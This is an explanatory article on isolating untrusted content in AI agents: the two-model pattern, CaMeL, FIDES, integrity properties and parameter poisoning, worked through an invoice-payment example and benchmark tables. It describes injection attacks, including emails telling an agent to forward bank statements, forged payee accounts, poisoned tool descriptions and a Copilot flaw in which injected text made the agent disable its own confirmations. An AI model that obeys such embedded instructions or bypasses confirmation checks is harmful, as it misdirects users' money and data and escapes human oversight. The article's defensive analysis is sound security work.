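# How untrusted data can still steer AI agents that are built to isolate it

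## How agents are split to keep untrusted text away from decisions

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model uses other software to carry out tasks, such as searching a mailbox, booking a flight or paying a bill. The agent reads emails, web pages and documents written by strangers, who can include instructions meant for the model. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and nobody has found a way to make a language model reliably immune to it. Some designers therefore split the agent between two models instead of trying to protect one. The planner decides which actions the agent takes and never reads untrusted content, meaning any text, image or data that someone other than the user or the operator could have written or altered. A quarantined model reads that content and has no tools. This prevents an outsider from adding actions to the agent's work, but the outsider's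 data still flows through the actions the planner chose and can determine who gets paid, how much, and what the user learns about it afterwards.

### Tool calls, the agent loop and prompt injection

The developer describes the available tools in the prompt. Because a language model only produces text, it requests a tool call by writing in an agreed format. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes about the simplest version, in which the model writes a line beginning `action:search_email`, and ordinary code detects the line, runs the search and pastes the results into the next prompt. As *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) points out, the application controls whether the requested call runs. Most of the defences below depend on this separation between requesting a call and running it.

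On each turn of an agent loop, the software sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and the result of every earlier tool call. The model then either requests another call or writes its final reply. Each message has a label showing who produced it, but the software joins them all into one string before the model processes them.

Prompt injection exploits the fact that a model receives its task and its data as one string. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) write the model as a function $F$ that receives a task prompt $p$ joined to some data $d$, so that its output is $F(p \,\|\, d)$. Nothing prevents $d from containing a task of its own. In their example, an agent has to fix a reported bug, and somebody has added to the bug report a request to create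 a file called backdoor.py. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) recalls that he named the problem after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as part of a database command. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call the attack indirect prompt injection when the instruction arrives in material the agent fetches and not from the user. The attacks discussed here are of this kind, in which the user is honest and the attacker can write only to places the agent will read.

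Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in the latest email from Novak Plumbing if it is under 500 euros, and to say what the work was. In an ordinary agent loop, the email's text goes into the same context the model uses to choose its next tool call. If the email ends with a request to forward the user's bank statements to some address, the model may follow it as if it came from the user. If it does, the software handles the resulting call like any other.

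### Why filters and training do not count as guarantees

The simpler remedies keep the agent's loop and try to make the model resist injected instructions. Developers fine-tune the model to give fetched text less authority than the user's words, or run a filter that deletes suspicious passages first. Other methods restate the user's task after the untrusted text ("sandwiching") or mark and encode that text to show its origin ("spotlighting"). All of these depend on learned behaviour, and *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) classes them as heuristics that make an attack harder without ruling it out.

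Published attack success rates have been a poor guide to how much harder defences make attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the rates originally published for most of them were near zero. Willison argues that a detector that catches 99% of attacks still fails by the standards of application security, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

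*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows that spotlighting is also limited in principle. It treats spotlighting as any reversible marking of the text and proves that, for every way a model could react to the raw text, some model reacts the same way to the marked text. Marking therefore protects an agent only if the agent's own model ignores marked instructions, and a benchmark of known attacks cannot establish that it will do so for attacks nobody has tried yet.

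Asking the user to approve every action avoids this difficulty, but Willison expected users to click "OK" as fast as they could, and an assistant that needs permission for everything saves little work.

### Willison's two models

The split designs assume that any model that reads the email may follow instructions in it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore say that once a model has taken in untrusted input, the system must make it impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Operating systems have long used a similar approach called privilege separation, in which a small trusted process keeps the dangerous powers and the processes that deal with outsiders can use those powers only through a narrow interface.

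Willison applied the idea to assistants in April 2023. His "privileged" model is the planner, which takes the user's request and can use tools. His quarantined model has no tools, and he assumed that it could "go rogue at any moment". A controller sits between the two models and is ordinary software with no language model in it.

In his example, a user requests a summary of their latest email, and the planner directs the work while receiving only variable names in place of the email and the summary. The planner first instructs the controller to fetch the email and call it `$VAR1`. The controller does so without passing the text to the planner, which then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model, stores the output as `$VAR2`, and reports to the planner only that the summary is done. The planner then instructs the controller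 to display `$VAR2` to the user.

Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the model's output is exactly one of those categories and pass it to the planner.

He called the result "pretty bad". It makes the software much more complicated, and a single later feature that leaks untrusted text to the planner defeats its purpose. The design also had a flaw that he learned of only two years later, from researchers at Google DeepMind. Suppose the user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner correctly says to email it to whatever address the quarantined model finds. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the document goes there even though every step of the plan is unchanged.

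### CaMeL: the whole plan first, as code

The DeepMind researchers proposed a successor called CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". As Willison describes it, the planner turns the user's request into a program in a cut-down version of Python, a language current models write well. A custom interpreter runs the program, calling the tools and the quarantined model as functions and storing each result in a variable. The planner writes the program before any tool returns anything, so the text of an email cannot influence which steps the program contains.

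Later papers that build on CaMeL describe more precisely what an attacker can still do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues write in *CaMeLoT* (2026) that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only change the value bound to a variable. Peters-Gill and colleagues add that such values may determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but cannot create a new one. Confining the agent to its plan in this way is called control-flow integrity, which is separate from data-flow integrity, the protection of the values inside the plan.

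CaMeL has a defense against the forged address. Its interpreter labels values with their provenance, meaning where they came from, and can check a policy before each tool call. For example, a policy might require the user's approval before the agent emails an untrusted recipient. But someone has to write these policies, and researchers often leave them out. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any, as did Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), so their experiments measure the split without policy checks.

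An agent that plans everything in advance must also anticipate every situation it might encounter. Foerster and colleagues compared CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, a benchmark whose tools have clear functions such as sending an email, with plans for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The AgentDojo plans averaged about 5 tool calls and 4 branches. With the planning method they devised for screens, plans averaged about 41 calls and 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used.

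### The invoice as a program

The Novak Plumbing request is closer to the simple end. A CaMeL-style planner might write the following, with letters marking where the email's content comes in.

```python
email = get_latest_email(sender="Novak Plumbing")   # A: the email enters

invoice = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the account number and the amount due in euros.",
    email,
    answer_form={"account": text, "amount": number} # B: it shapes both values
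)

if invoice.amount < 500:                            # C: it decides whether to pay
    pay(
        account=invoice.account,                    # D: it sets who is paid
        amount=invoice.amount                       # E: it sets how much
    )

work = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Describe the work in two sentences.",
    email,
    answer_form=text
)
show_to_user(work)                                  # F: it sets what the user reads
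```

Everything else comes from the user's request, including the supplier's name, the limit of 500, the order of the steps and the fact that the program makes only one payment. The quarantined model may well act on a line in the email about forwarding bank statements, but it has no tools, and no step in the program forwards anything. If a line in the email supplies a different account number, however, the program runs exactly as the planner wrote it and pays the wrong person.

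At point A, even a genuine Novak invoice counts as untrusted content, since neither the user nor the operator wrote it. If the mail tool matches senders by display name, anyone who calls themselves Novak Plumbing can supply the "latest email".

### Planning one step at a time

For agents that cannot decide everything at the start, Costa and colleagues built FIDES, which keeps calling the planner after each step. If showing a tool's result would make the conversation less trusted or more confidential than it already is, FIDES stores the result under a new variable name and adds only the name to the conversation. The planner can pass that name to a later tool, and the software fills in the real value just before the call. Other results stay visible, so the planner can still read, for instance, a trusted company record.

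Hidden results are enough for tasks that Costa and colleagues call data independent, meaning that the same sequence of calls and the same final response work whatever the data are. Forwarding the three newest emails to a colleague is one example. Paying Novak is not data independent, because an invoice for 480 euros calls for a payment and one for 620 does not, so the planner has to find out something about the amount.

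FIDES gives the planner two ways to learn what a variable contains. The planner can open the variable, which brings the untrusted text into its context, and a suitable policy then bars it from making consequential calls. Or it can ask a quarantined model a question and specify the format of the answer, which is enforced by constrained decoding, a technique that lets the model generate only text that fits the format. If the planner asks whether the amount is under 500, the answer can only be yes or no, and a policy may allow the planner to act on it. The protection depends heavily on such policies. Costa and colleagues found that with the policy checks switched off, every planner they examined, including FIDES, was open to practical injection attacks.

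CaMeL's program shows both outcomes of the test at C before the email arrives, so a reviewer can inspect the agent's behaviour beforehand. FIDES has no complete program to check in advance, because its planner chooses the next action only after it receives the answer. Neither approach works well when the untrusted text contains the steps themselves, as when a user says "do what this email asks".

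### A planner that receives only typed answers

Jacob and colleagues built their design around Willison's exception. It is meant for tasks where hidden variables are useless, such as fixing a bug that a stranger has reported. A planner given only a variable name in place of the report would have to guess which of several thousand files to open. In their system, the quarantined model may pass the planner integers, floating-point numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list that the developer has vetted, but not free text. The model can send several of these values at once, but the designers cap how many so that nobody can spell out a message in numbers.

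One of their test agents shops online and has to weigh customer reviews, any of which could hide an injection. The quarantined model therefore turns each review into two integers, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is, and the planner bases its decision on these numbers. Injected commands never succeeded in tests of this agent and two others.

That result covers only attacks that replace the agent's task with another, and Jacob and colleagues exclude false or misleading inputs from their threat model. A seller's glowing fake reviews therefore do not count as an attack, even if they raise the integers and lead the agent to buy the product. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept a similar risk in an example where an agent gathers this month's invoices for the accounts department and a separate quarantined model answers yes or no for each file. A malicious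 file can still pass itself off as an invoice, but its author could also have planted a real one.

For the Novak request, this kind of planner could receive the amount as a number. It could not receive the account number, because European account numbers contain letters and fit none of the four types. The account number would have to stay in a hidden variable, which the design also permits, and the planner would order the payment without seeing the account number.

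### What the attacker controls

The harm that can come through points B to F depends on how much an attacker can influence the quarantined model. From here on, we assume the worst, that *an attacker who controls the content controls everything the quarantined model returns, within its declared form*. In the invoice program, the attacker can therefore pick any text as the account, any number as the amount and any wording for the summary. If the planner had asked a yes-or-no question, the attacker could pick the answer.

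Security researchers already reason in a similar way. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a post on the paper of that name, advises assuming that anyone who gets their text into a prompt has complete control over what the model does next. Dongol formalizes this for the two-model pattern by letting the attacker choose the function that turns a query into an answer. The function can use everything in the query, including private data. For example, if the planner sent the user's bank balance with the email to ask whether the user can afford the repair, the attacker could make the answer depend on the balance.

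Real models resist many injections, so the assumption overstates what a typical attacker achieves. It is still reasonable, partly because defences have been broken before. A stronger reason, in the invoice case, is that the attacker may not need an injection. If the quarantined model accurately reads a forged invoice with the wrong account number, the agent makes the same payment as it would under a hidden instruction, and training the quarantined model to ignore instructions doesn't prevent this.

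The defences rely on limits to this assumption. It covers only the calls in which the quarantined model processes the attacker's content, which is why the accounts example uses a fresh model for each file. It also presumes that ordinary software enforces the declared form, through constrained decoding or a check on the output. Without that enforcement, the model could return a paragraph where the plan expects a number. Finally, the attacker cannot change the plan, but may be able to guess it easily. Foerster and colleagues suppose an attacker who knows the user's task and the agent's tools and can roughly predict the plan. Someone who sends out false invoices is in much the same position, since they can easily guess that an assistant will look for an account number and an amount, or that a small bill will go through more easily than a large one.

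## What isolation guarantees and what it leaves open

Someone who sends a false invoice to the split agent cannot make it forward the user's bank statements, but may still get paid. In computer security, three properties limit an outsider's influence. From weakest to strongest, they are control-flow integrity, data-flow integrity and non-interference. The split provides control-flow integrity. Many useful tasks, including the Novak payment, are incompatible with non-interference.

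### Three properties of increasing strength

Let $p$ be the plan and $u$ the untrusted content processed at run time. Running the plan produces a sequence of actions with their arguments, $T(p,u)$. Everything the user and operator supply stays the same, and only $u$ varies.

An agent has control-flow integrity if every action in $T(p,u)$ belongs to the plan, whatever $u$ contains. Foerster and colleagues describe this as the planner fixing which calls run, in what order and under what conditions.

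Data-flow integrity adds protection for the values inside the plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) defines it for agents as the requirement that untrusted data $u$ neither selects the branch that runs nor sets security-critical arguments. Security-critical arguments are those that determine whom or what an action affects, such as a recipient, an amount or a file. Less important values, such as the wording of a message, may still vary with $u$.

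Non-interference removes that freedom too, because it requires $T(p,u) = T(p,u')$ for any two contents $u$ and $u'$. *AgentSecBench* (2026) describes the classical test as whether varying a protected input can affect an observable output. For an agent's integrity, the input is the attacker's text and the output is whatever agent behaviour the designer decides matters. If that includes the text shown to the user, an agent that summarises a stranger's email cannot satisfy non-interference.

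The invoice program has control-flow integrity but not data-flow integrity, because the email supplies the account number and determines whether the program pays. An agent that summarises three emails and sends the summary to a colleague named by the user has both, because the plan has no branches and the recipient comes from the user. It lacks non-interference because an instruction in one of the emails could make the summary empty, as Costa and colleagues note about a similar example. An agent that pays Novak a fixed 450 euros a month, to an account number the user typed, has all three properties because it never reads the email.

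### Why an outsider cannot add an action

Isolation protects control-flow integrity because the planner reads only trusted input and the interpreter runs only the plan. An outsider's text therefore cannot add a step, either when the plan is written or when it runs. This protection does not depend on how well a model resists injection, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It holds only if the deployed system meets both conditions.

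Along with the user's message, the planner reads the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions. Costa and colleagues assume that these instructions and descriptions are trustworthy, which is a substantial assumption when the tools come from third parties. Many agents now connect to outside tool servers through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and Zingrillo and colleagues point out that a malicious server can hide instructions in a tool's description. The planner may read that description before the agent has visited any website. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) adds that agents rarely verify that tools are trustworthy, and that an outside provider can change a tool's definition over time. Zingrillo and colleagues have the user approve each description and store a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. This detects later changes, but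 the user may have approved a dishonest description in the first place.

Untrusted text can also reach the planner through sources that look safe. Dongol gives the example of a calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations, and also warns about memory that carries over text from an earlier session. *Agenra* (2026) notes that a trusted retrieval tool can still return text that an attacker wrote. A user who pastes the supplier's email into the request also exposes the planner to untrusted text. FIDES deliberately relaxes isolation by letting its planner read short typed answers about untrusted content.

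The claim that only the plan runs depends on the interpreter being correct and the agent having no other route to the tools. If the interpreter pasted the account number into the program's source code and then ran the result, an email could add steps, just as SQL injection adds database commands. The claim would also fail for an agent with a browser outside the interpreter's control, because the browser's requests would bypass the plan.

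The guarantees of isolation also depend on the tools doing what their descriptions say and nothing else. Zingrillo and colleagues tested their defence on 1,223 cases from MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tools. In 1,210 of them, the attack changed which tool the agent called or what arguments it used, and the defence blocked them all by checking the calls. In the other 13, the harmful call was identical to the legitimate one but the server did something different, which checking the call cannot reveal. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) treats tool integrity as a separate condition for the same reason, and gives the example of an image-generation add-on with hidden code that steals the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines.

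When an agent operates a screen, even a tool that works as described may not have a fixed effect. The same mouse click can open a harmless tab or confirm a wire transfer. This may explain two results that seem to conflict. Zingrillo and colleagues tested the plain two-model design of Foerster and colleagues, and it blocked all 51 prompt-injection attacks they took from the OS-Harm benchmark. But in their own benchmark, 89% of a small set of attacks meant to introduce an action outside the plan succeeded. They counted an attack as successful when the harmful request reached the network or a tool server, so a planned click that landed on the wrong button could have counted.

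Control-flow integrity also requires only that the agent's actions match the plan. If the planner misreads the request and writes two payments into the plan, the agent makes both and still satisfies control-flow integrity.

### The reachable outcomes of the invoice program

The reachable outcomes of a plan are all the action sequences, with their arguments, that it could produce for some untrusted content. If $U$ is everything an outsider could put in the email, they form the set $R(p) = \{T(p,u) : u \in U\}$. For the invoice program, the worst-case assumption lets the attacker choose any account $a$, any amount $m$ and any text $w$ for the description of the work. Leaving out the steps that only read the email, this gives

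$$R(p) = \{[\text{show}(w)]\} \,\cup\, \{[\text{pay}(a,m),\ \text{show}(w)] : m < 500\}.$$

The program can therefore make at most one payment, of less than 500 euros, to any account, and then show the user any text. It cannot forward a bank statement. As written, the test would accept a negative amount, so the payment tool has to refuse those. The limit applies to each run separately, so the attacker can try again if the user makes the same request next month.

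Small details of the plan can greatly change the set of reachable outcomes. The invoice program extracts the amount once and uses the same value in the test and in the payment. If the planner had instead written two questions, one for the amount to test and one for the amount to pay, the attacker could answer 480 to the first and 48,000 to the second. The program would still run the 500-euro test, but the reachable outcomes would include payments of any size.

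Fixing the account number shrinks the set of possible payment outcomes. There are 49,999 amounts from 0.01 to 499.99 euros, so if the bank can pay $A$ accounts, the program has $1 + 49{,}999A$ possible outcomes, counting no payment as one. If the program takes Novak's account number from the user's saved payees, an impostor can no longer collect the money, and $A$ is 1, which leaves 50,000 outcomes. If the user also states the exact amount, the agent can only pay that amount or pay nothing. These counts do not measure harm, since one payment to a thief can be worse than thousands of possible overpayments to a plumber.

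*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) turns this kind of reasoning into a formal test. It compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but whose model treats untrusted content purely as data and never follows instructions in it. The agent has "relative integrity" if, for every sequence of effects an attacker can cause, the reference agent could produce the same sequence given the same trusted inputs and some untrusted content.

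Dongol illustrates the test with an agent that has to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the email says to change the payee to Mallory and the agent obeys, the agent passes, because an invoice naming Mallory as payee would make the reference agent do the same. If the email says to make an extra £1,000 payment to Mallory, or to delete the email afterwards, an agent that obeys fails, because no invoice would make the reference agent do either. An agent can therefore pass the test and still make an unsafe payment. Passing means that the injected instruction gave the attacker nothing a false invoice would not have given, and that the fix should be made in the plan.

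The set of reachable outcomes also doesn't show what an attacker must know to bring one about. Dongol models a support desk where the quarantined model receives a customer's email and the credential on file, and must answer whether the email contains that credential. If it answers yes, the agent replies with the order details. An attacker who doesn't know the credential writes "you have verified me", and the model answers yes. A genuine customer would have received the same reply, so the set of outcomes is unchanged and relative integrity holds, even though the attacker obtained the details without the credential. Dongol fixes this by having the model only extract whatever credential the email contains, and having ordinary code compare it with the one on file.

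### Tools that make almost anything reachable

A shell is a tool that runs any command on a computer. If a plan contains the step `run(command)` and takes the command from the email, the reachable outcomes include nearly everything the user's account can do on that machine. The agent still has control-flow integrity, because it makes exactly the one call in the plan. The set of reachable outcomes can stay small if the planner writes the command itself, so the danger comes from combining a general tool with an argument that an outsider controls.

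Tools that look narrower, such as one that writes files, can also let an attacker run commands. GitHub Copilot's agent mode had a vulnerability of this kind (CVE-2025-53773). The agent asked for confirmation before running terminal commands but could write project files without asking, including one with a setting that turned off every confirmation. In the attack Dongol describes, a comment in a source file made the agent change that setting and then run a command. Copilot was not a split agent, but a split agent would have a similar weakness if its plan let untrusted content choose both a file's name and its contents.

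### Earlier attacks that left the control flow intact

Software security faced a similar problem two decades ago. Bugs such as buffer overflows let attackers overwrite parts of a running program's memory. Most attacks overwrote control data, which determines what code the processor runs next, so defences concentrated on protecting control flow. In *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2005) showed on real file transfer, remote login and web servers that attackers could do equally serious damage by changing other data and leaving control flow alone.

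One of their attacks was on WU-FTPD, a widely used file-transfer server. After an ordinary user called Alice logs in, the server runs with her limited rights. For some transfers it briefly takes on the rights of root, the administrator account, and then returns to Alice's by looking up a stored copy of her user number. Logged in as Alice, the researchers used a memory bug to overwrite that number with 0, which is root's. The next time the server should have returned to Alice's rights, it kept root's. Alice could then download the password file, add an entry that gave her root access, and upload it again. The attack never made the server run any foreign code.

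Chen and colleagues expected attackers to turn to such methods once defences made control hijacking impossible. *Exploitation Techniques and Defenses for Data-Oriented Attacks* (Cheng, Liljestrand and colleagues, 2019) later reported that these attacks can do significant damage even with control-flow defences in place. They are also Turing-complete, according to *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (Chong, 2025), so in principle an attacker can use them to make the victim program perform any computation.

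Chen and colleagues identified four kinds of data worth attacking: configuration data, user identity data, user input and decision-making data. Agents have close equivalents, such as Copilot's settings file (configuration data) and the answer to "is the amount under 500?" (decision-making data). Their attack on user input passes a check with a legitimate value, then changes the value before the program uses it. The plan that asks for the amount twice has the same weakness.

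The server attacks differ from a false invoice in one respect, which is that they needed a bug that let the attacker write to places the programmer never intended. *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* describes them as subverting the program's intended data flow. A false invoice follows the intended data flow, because the plan takes the account number from the email. A defence that only checks whether each value came from its intended source would let the payment through.

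### Why a useful agent cannot ignore untrusted content

One response is to forbid the influence altogether, as in Biba's integrity model, from a 1977 report for the MITRE Corporation. In Dongol's summary, low-integrity data must not flow to high-integrity objects, which mirrors the rule that secret data must not flow to public places. If the email has low integrity and the payment has high integrity, the model forbids the payment in the invoice program. The agent could pay only if the account number, the amount and the decision to pay all came from trusted sources.

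Whether an agent can work under such a rule depends on the task. Costa and colleagues define a task $t$ by the user's query, the available tools and a set $D$ of possible starting states of the data, including the mailbox. For each state $d$, they write $[\![t]\!]\,d$ for the set of action sequences that solve the task. The task is data independent if

$$\bigcap_{d \in D} \big([\![t]\!]\,d\big)_{|\neg \text{Query}} \neq \varnothing .$$

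The subscript means that queries to models don't count. If the intersection is empty, the task is data dependent. The intersection is empty for the Novak request because every solution for a mailbox with a 480-euro invoice contains a payment, and no solution for a mailbox with a 620-euro invoice contains one.

Data-dependent tasks are common in some settings. Costa and colleagues classified about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its workplace chat (Slack) tasks as data dependent, compared with 10% of its travel tasks and 5% of its office tasks.

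Data independence applies to which calls a task makes, not the values passed to them, since a call can refer to a value by its variable name. In this sense, "pay whatever Novak's latest email asks for" is data independent because it always needs exactly one payment. But the email still decides who gets the money, so a data-independent task can lack data-flow integrity.

An agent cannot satisfy non-interference and always handle the original Novak request correctly. Suppose the two mailboxes differ only in text that an attacker could have written. Non-interference requires the agent to act identically on both, but no sequence of actions is right for both, so the agent must get at least one wrong, however good its model is. The conflict would disappear if the decision depended on something an outsider cannot write, such as a limit in the user's own records.

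The same reasoning rules out strict data-flow integrity here, because the amount in the email has to select the branch. The defence that Zingrillo and colleagues built instead lets an attacker-supplied value select a branch or fill an argument, provided the value satisfies limits that the plan fixed beforehand. Costa and colleagues also found non-interference too restrictive for protecting secrets, so they adopted explicit secrecy, a weaker property that does not cover implicit flows.

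Another exception to isolation is endorsement, a deliberate decision to use an untrusted value where the system normally requires a trusted one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves that plans without any endorsement comply with the security policy, as long as developers label the data sources correctly and keep the checks on sensitive tools. A plan that endorses untrusted data can carry it past those checks, and the two attacks that succeeded in the paper's tests worked this way. Dongol also sees a practical difficulty. A conventional program needs its endorsements written only once, but a model chooses an agent's behaviour anew for each task, so somebody would have to write endorsements for each task too.

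### An honest price rise and a forged invoice

Suppose Novak, a plumber, used to charge 420 euros for a yearly service and now charges 460. The user wants the agent to pay the new price, so the amount has to pass from the email through the quarantined model to the payment. Now suppose a forger sends an invoice for 460 euros with a different account number. Its values take the same route. A rule based only on the route must either block both payments, which leaves Novak unpaid, or allow both.

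Costa and colleagues mention that mail servers can authenticate sender addresses. This would expose an impostor who only uses Novak's name, but not someone who had broken into Novak's mailbox. Paying only to the stored account number would stop the intruder from collecting the money, but would make it harder for Novak to change banks.

If Novak itself pads the bill by 40 euros, the sender and account number are genuine, and the email could be identical to one announcing an honest price rise, so no model could distinguish the two by their text. A quote for 420 euros that the user had accepted would show that something was wrong, as long as the agent read it from the user's own records and not from another email.

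## Recipients, amounts and other values that fill an approved action

The user asked for a payment to Novak Plumbing, and the plan makes exactly one payment. But if the account number comes from a forger's email, the money goes to the forger. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, call this kind of attack parameter poisoning. The agent calls the right tool at the right time, so a defence that looks for unexpected actions won't detect the attack. Data-flow integrity is meant to protect security-critical arguments such as the account number.

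### The forged account number, step by step

Suppose a forger emails the user under the display name Novak Plumbing and attaches a plausible 480-euro invoice for a boiler service. At point A in the program, the mail tool returns this message as the latest one from Novak. At B, the quarantined model correctly extracts the forger's account number and the amount 480 from the invoice. At C, 480 is less than 500, so the program continues, and at D and E the payment tool sends 480 euros to the forger. At F, the user reads that Novak serviced the boiler.

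A filter for hidden instructions would not catch the forged Novak invoice, which has an account number in the usual place and no text addressed to the assistant. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a similar case where such text is present. The user asks an agent to pay a December bill, and a passage in the bill tells the agent to send money to the attacker's account. A filter called PIGuard, which scores each sentence, removes that passage and reduces the success rate of the fixed-wording attack to zero.

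The planner can avoid the theft by taking the account from somewhere else:

```python
payee = get_saved_payee("Novak Plumbing")   # the user's own record

if invoice.account != payee.account:
    stop_and_tell_user("This invoice names a different account.")
elif invoice.amount < 500:
    pay(account=payee.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The payment now goes to the saved account whatever the email contains. The comparison in the third line is an additional check that warns the user about a forgery or a genuine change of bank. A forger can still cause an unwanted payment to Novak by copying Novak's real account number, because the amount comes from the email.

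### Three sources for one argument

An argument can come from the user's request, from a record the user controls, or from content an outsider wrote. In the revised program, the name Novak Plumbing and the limit of 500 come from the user, the account comes from the list of saved payees, and the amount comes from the email. People seldom type account numbers into a request, so a payment's security often depends on where the agent looks them up.

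One argument can also have several sources. If the user asks the agent to pay half of a bill that came by email, the fraction comes from the request and the total from the email, so whoever wrote the email can change the amount paid. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) therefore records a set of sources for every argument of every tool call, and treats a value of unknown origin as adversarial. It also counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row led to a value. An account number from a web page that the agent found through a link in an email would have a count of two.

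Records the user controls can contain text written by other people. A bank maintains the user's transaction history, for example, but whoever sent the money wrote the note attached to each transfer. Wang, Ma and colleagues therefore divide a tool's output into fields and rate the trustworthiness of each one separately. Untrusted text does not get a higher rating by claiming authority.

How a value got into the record also matters. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system whose private data store accepts an item only after the user confirms it. When an item is missing, GAAP prompts the user to type it in or to confirm a value that a search agent suggests. A number typed in from a contract has an independent source, but a user who confirms a number the agent found in an email might be saving a forged one.

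Whether a source may set a value depends on the task as well. Wang, Ma and colleagues write this as a relation

$$A_T(r,f) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if source } r \text{ may support fact } f \text{ under task } T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For the Novak request, the relation would be 1 for the email and the amount, and 0 for the email and the account number. If the user had written "Novak has changed banks, use the account in today's email", it would be 1 for both, and the user would again be exposed to the forger, but by their own choice.

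### Message bodies and recipients

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page has to influence the body of the email, but it should not influence the recipient. A rule that treats the email call as a single unit cannot make this distinction, so it either blocks the summary or lets the page determine where the summary is sent.

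Fan and colleagues give each argument one of six roles. A *target* is a destination, such as a recipient, account or web address. A *command* is something a machine will execute. A *credential* is a secret, such as a password. A *selector* picks out an object, and a *control* argument changes how the tool behaves. *Content* is the text the action carries, and outside text normally belongs in this role.

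Each argument still needs a role. Fan and colleagues assigned roles automatically from the arguments' names, types and descriptions, and got 87.1% right on 20 real tools. A recipient or a file path is easy to classify, but an argument called "query" or "filter" may not be. The reference line on a bank transfer, for example, looks like content, but the supplier may use it to decide which customer's bill has been settled.

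Untrusted text in a message body can do harm too. If the web page's author gets a fraudulent link into the summary, the boss receives it from a colleague's address. Fan and colleagues' guarantee does not cover harmful text inside permitted content. An email can also disclose data the user did not want to share, even when the user requested the email and the recipient is correct. In an example from *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, a user asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate, and the report includes sensitive data.

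Some tasks, such as replying to a customer who left an address in a web form, need an outsider to supply the recipient. A rule that recipients must be trusted, like those provenance systems enforce, would block that reply unless the user approved it.

### How often poisoned values get through

Wang, Ma and colleagues built a benchmark for this attack, FactAuthBench, based on AgentDojo's banking, travel, office and workplace chat tasks. In each of its 144 pairs of cases, the agent does the same task once with clean data and once with attacker-written content, such as a review or a transaction note. The attack succeeds if the attacker's value appears in a tool call that the agent executes.

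| Defence | Attack success, Qwen3.6-27B | Attack success, GPT-4o | Clean tasks completed, Qwen3.6-27B | Clean tasks completed, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.06% | 57.64% | 90.28% | 81.94% |
| Spotlighting | 69.44% | 59.72% | 92.36% | 84.72% |
| CaMeL with policies | 0.69% | 2.08% | 43.75% | 39.58% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.03% | 5.56% | 82.64% | 73.61% |

Spotlighting reduced the rate for one model and slightly raised it for the other. CaMeL nearly eliminated the attack, but its policies were switched on, so the figures do not show the effect of splitting work between two models alone. It also completed less than half as many attack-free tasks as an unprotected agent.

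Wang, Ma and colleagues' own defence, AuthorityFlow, works out the relation $A_T$ from the user's request, fixes it before checking any arguments, and then traces each argument to its supporting evidence. It preserves more of the agent's usefulness than CaMeL but lets more attacks through. Blocking a poisoned call also does not finish the user's task. Under attack, the Qwen agent with AuthorityFlow completed only 27.08% of tasks, compared with 58.33% when an extra step tried to repair the blocked call.

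### Tasks that have to rely on what the agent finds

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 78 papers on attacks and defences and found that most of the defences assume this problem does not arise. They call a task context-dependent if the user authorises the agent to decide what to do based on what it observes at run time. By their count, 34 of 41 defences could not handle such tasks on their own. None of the five existing benchmarks they examined contained any, so a defence could score well by ignoring everything the agent read.

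Their own benchmark, AgentPI, has five types of context-dependent task, each with a matching attack.

| Task type | Example of a user's request | What the attacker's text does |
|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | Check a refund, then transfer that sum to savings | Orders a bill payment instead |
| Parameter filling | Send a colleague half the cost of the team dinner | Adds a false "correction" to the total |
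| Conditional decision | Transfer money only if the balance is above $5,000 | Makes a false claim about the balance |
| Calculation | Send a rebate to the client who made the largest payment | Names a different client as the largest payer |
| Delegated authority | Read a cancellation code from a payment record and use it | Adds an order for another transfer |

Novak's account number and amount are examples of parameter filling. The 500-euro limit is a conditional decision, which involves choosing between approved branches.

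AgentPI has 200 cases, ten for each combination of the five attacks and four settings (banking, travel, office and workplace chat). The agent has 66 tools, and the tool outputs that carry the attacks average about 280 tokens. Wang, Li and colleagues ran every test on one small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the rates may not carry over to stronger models.

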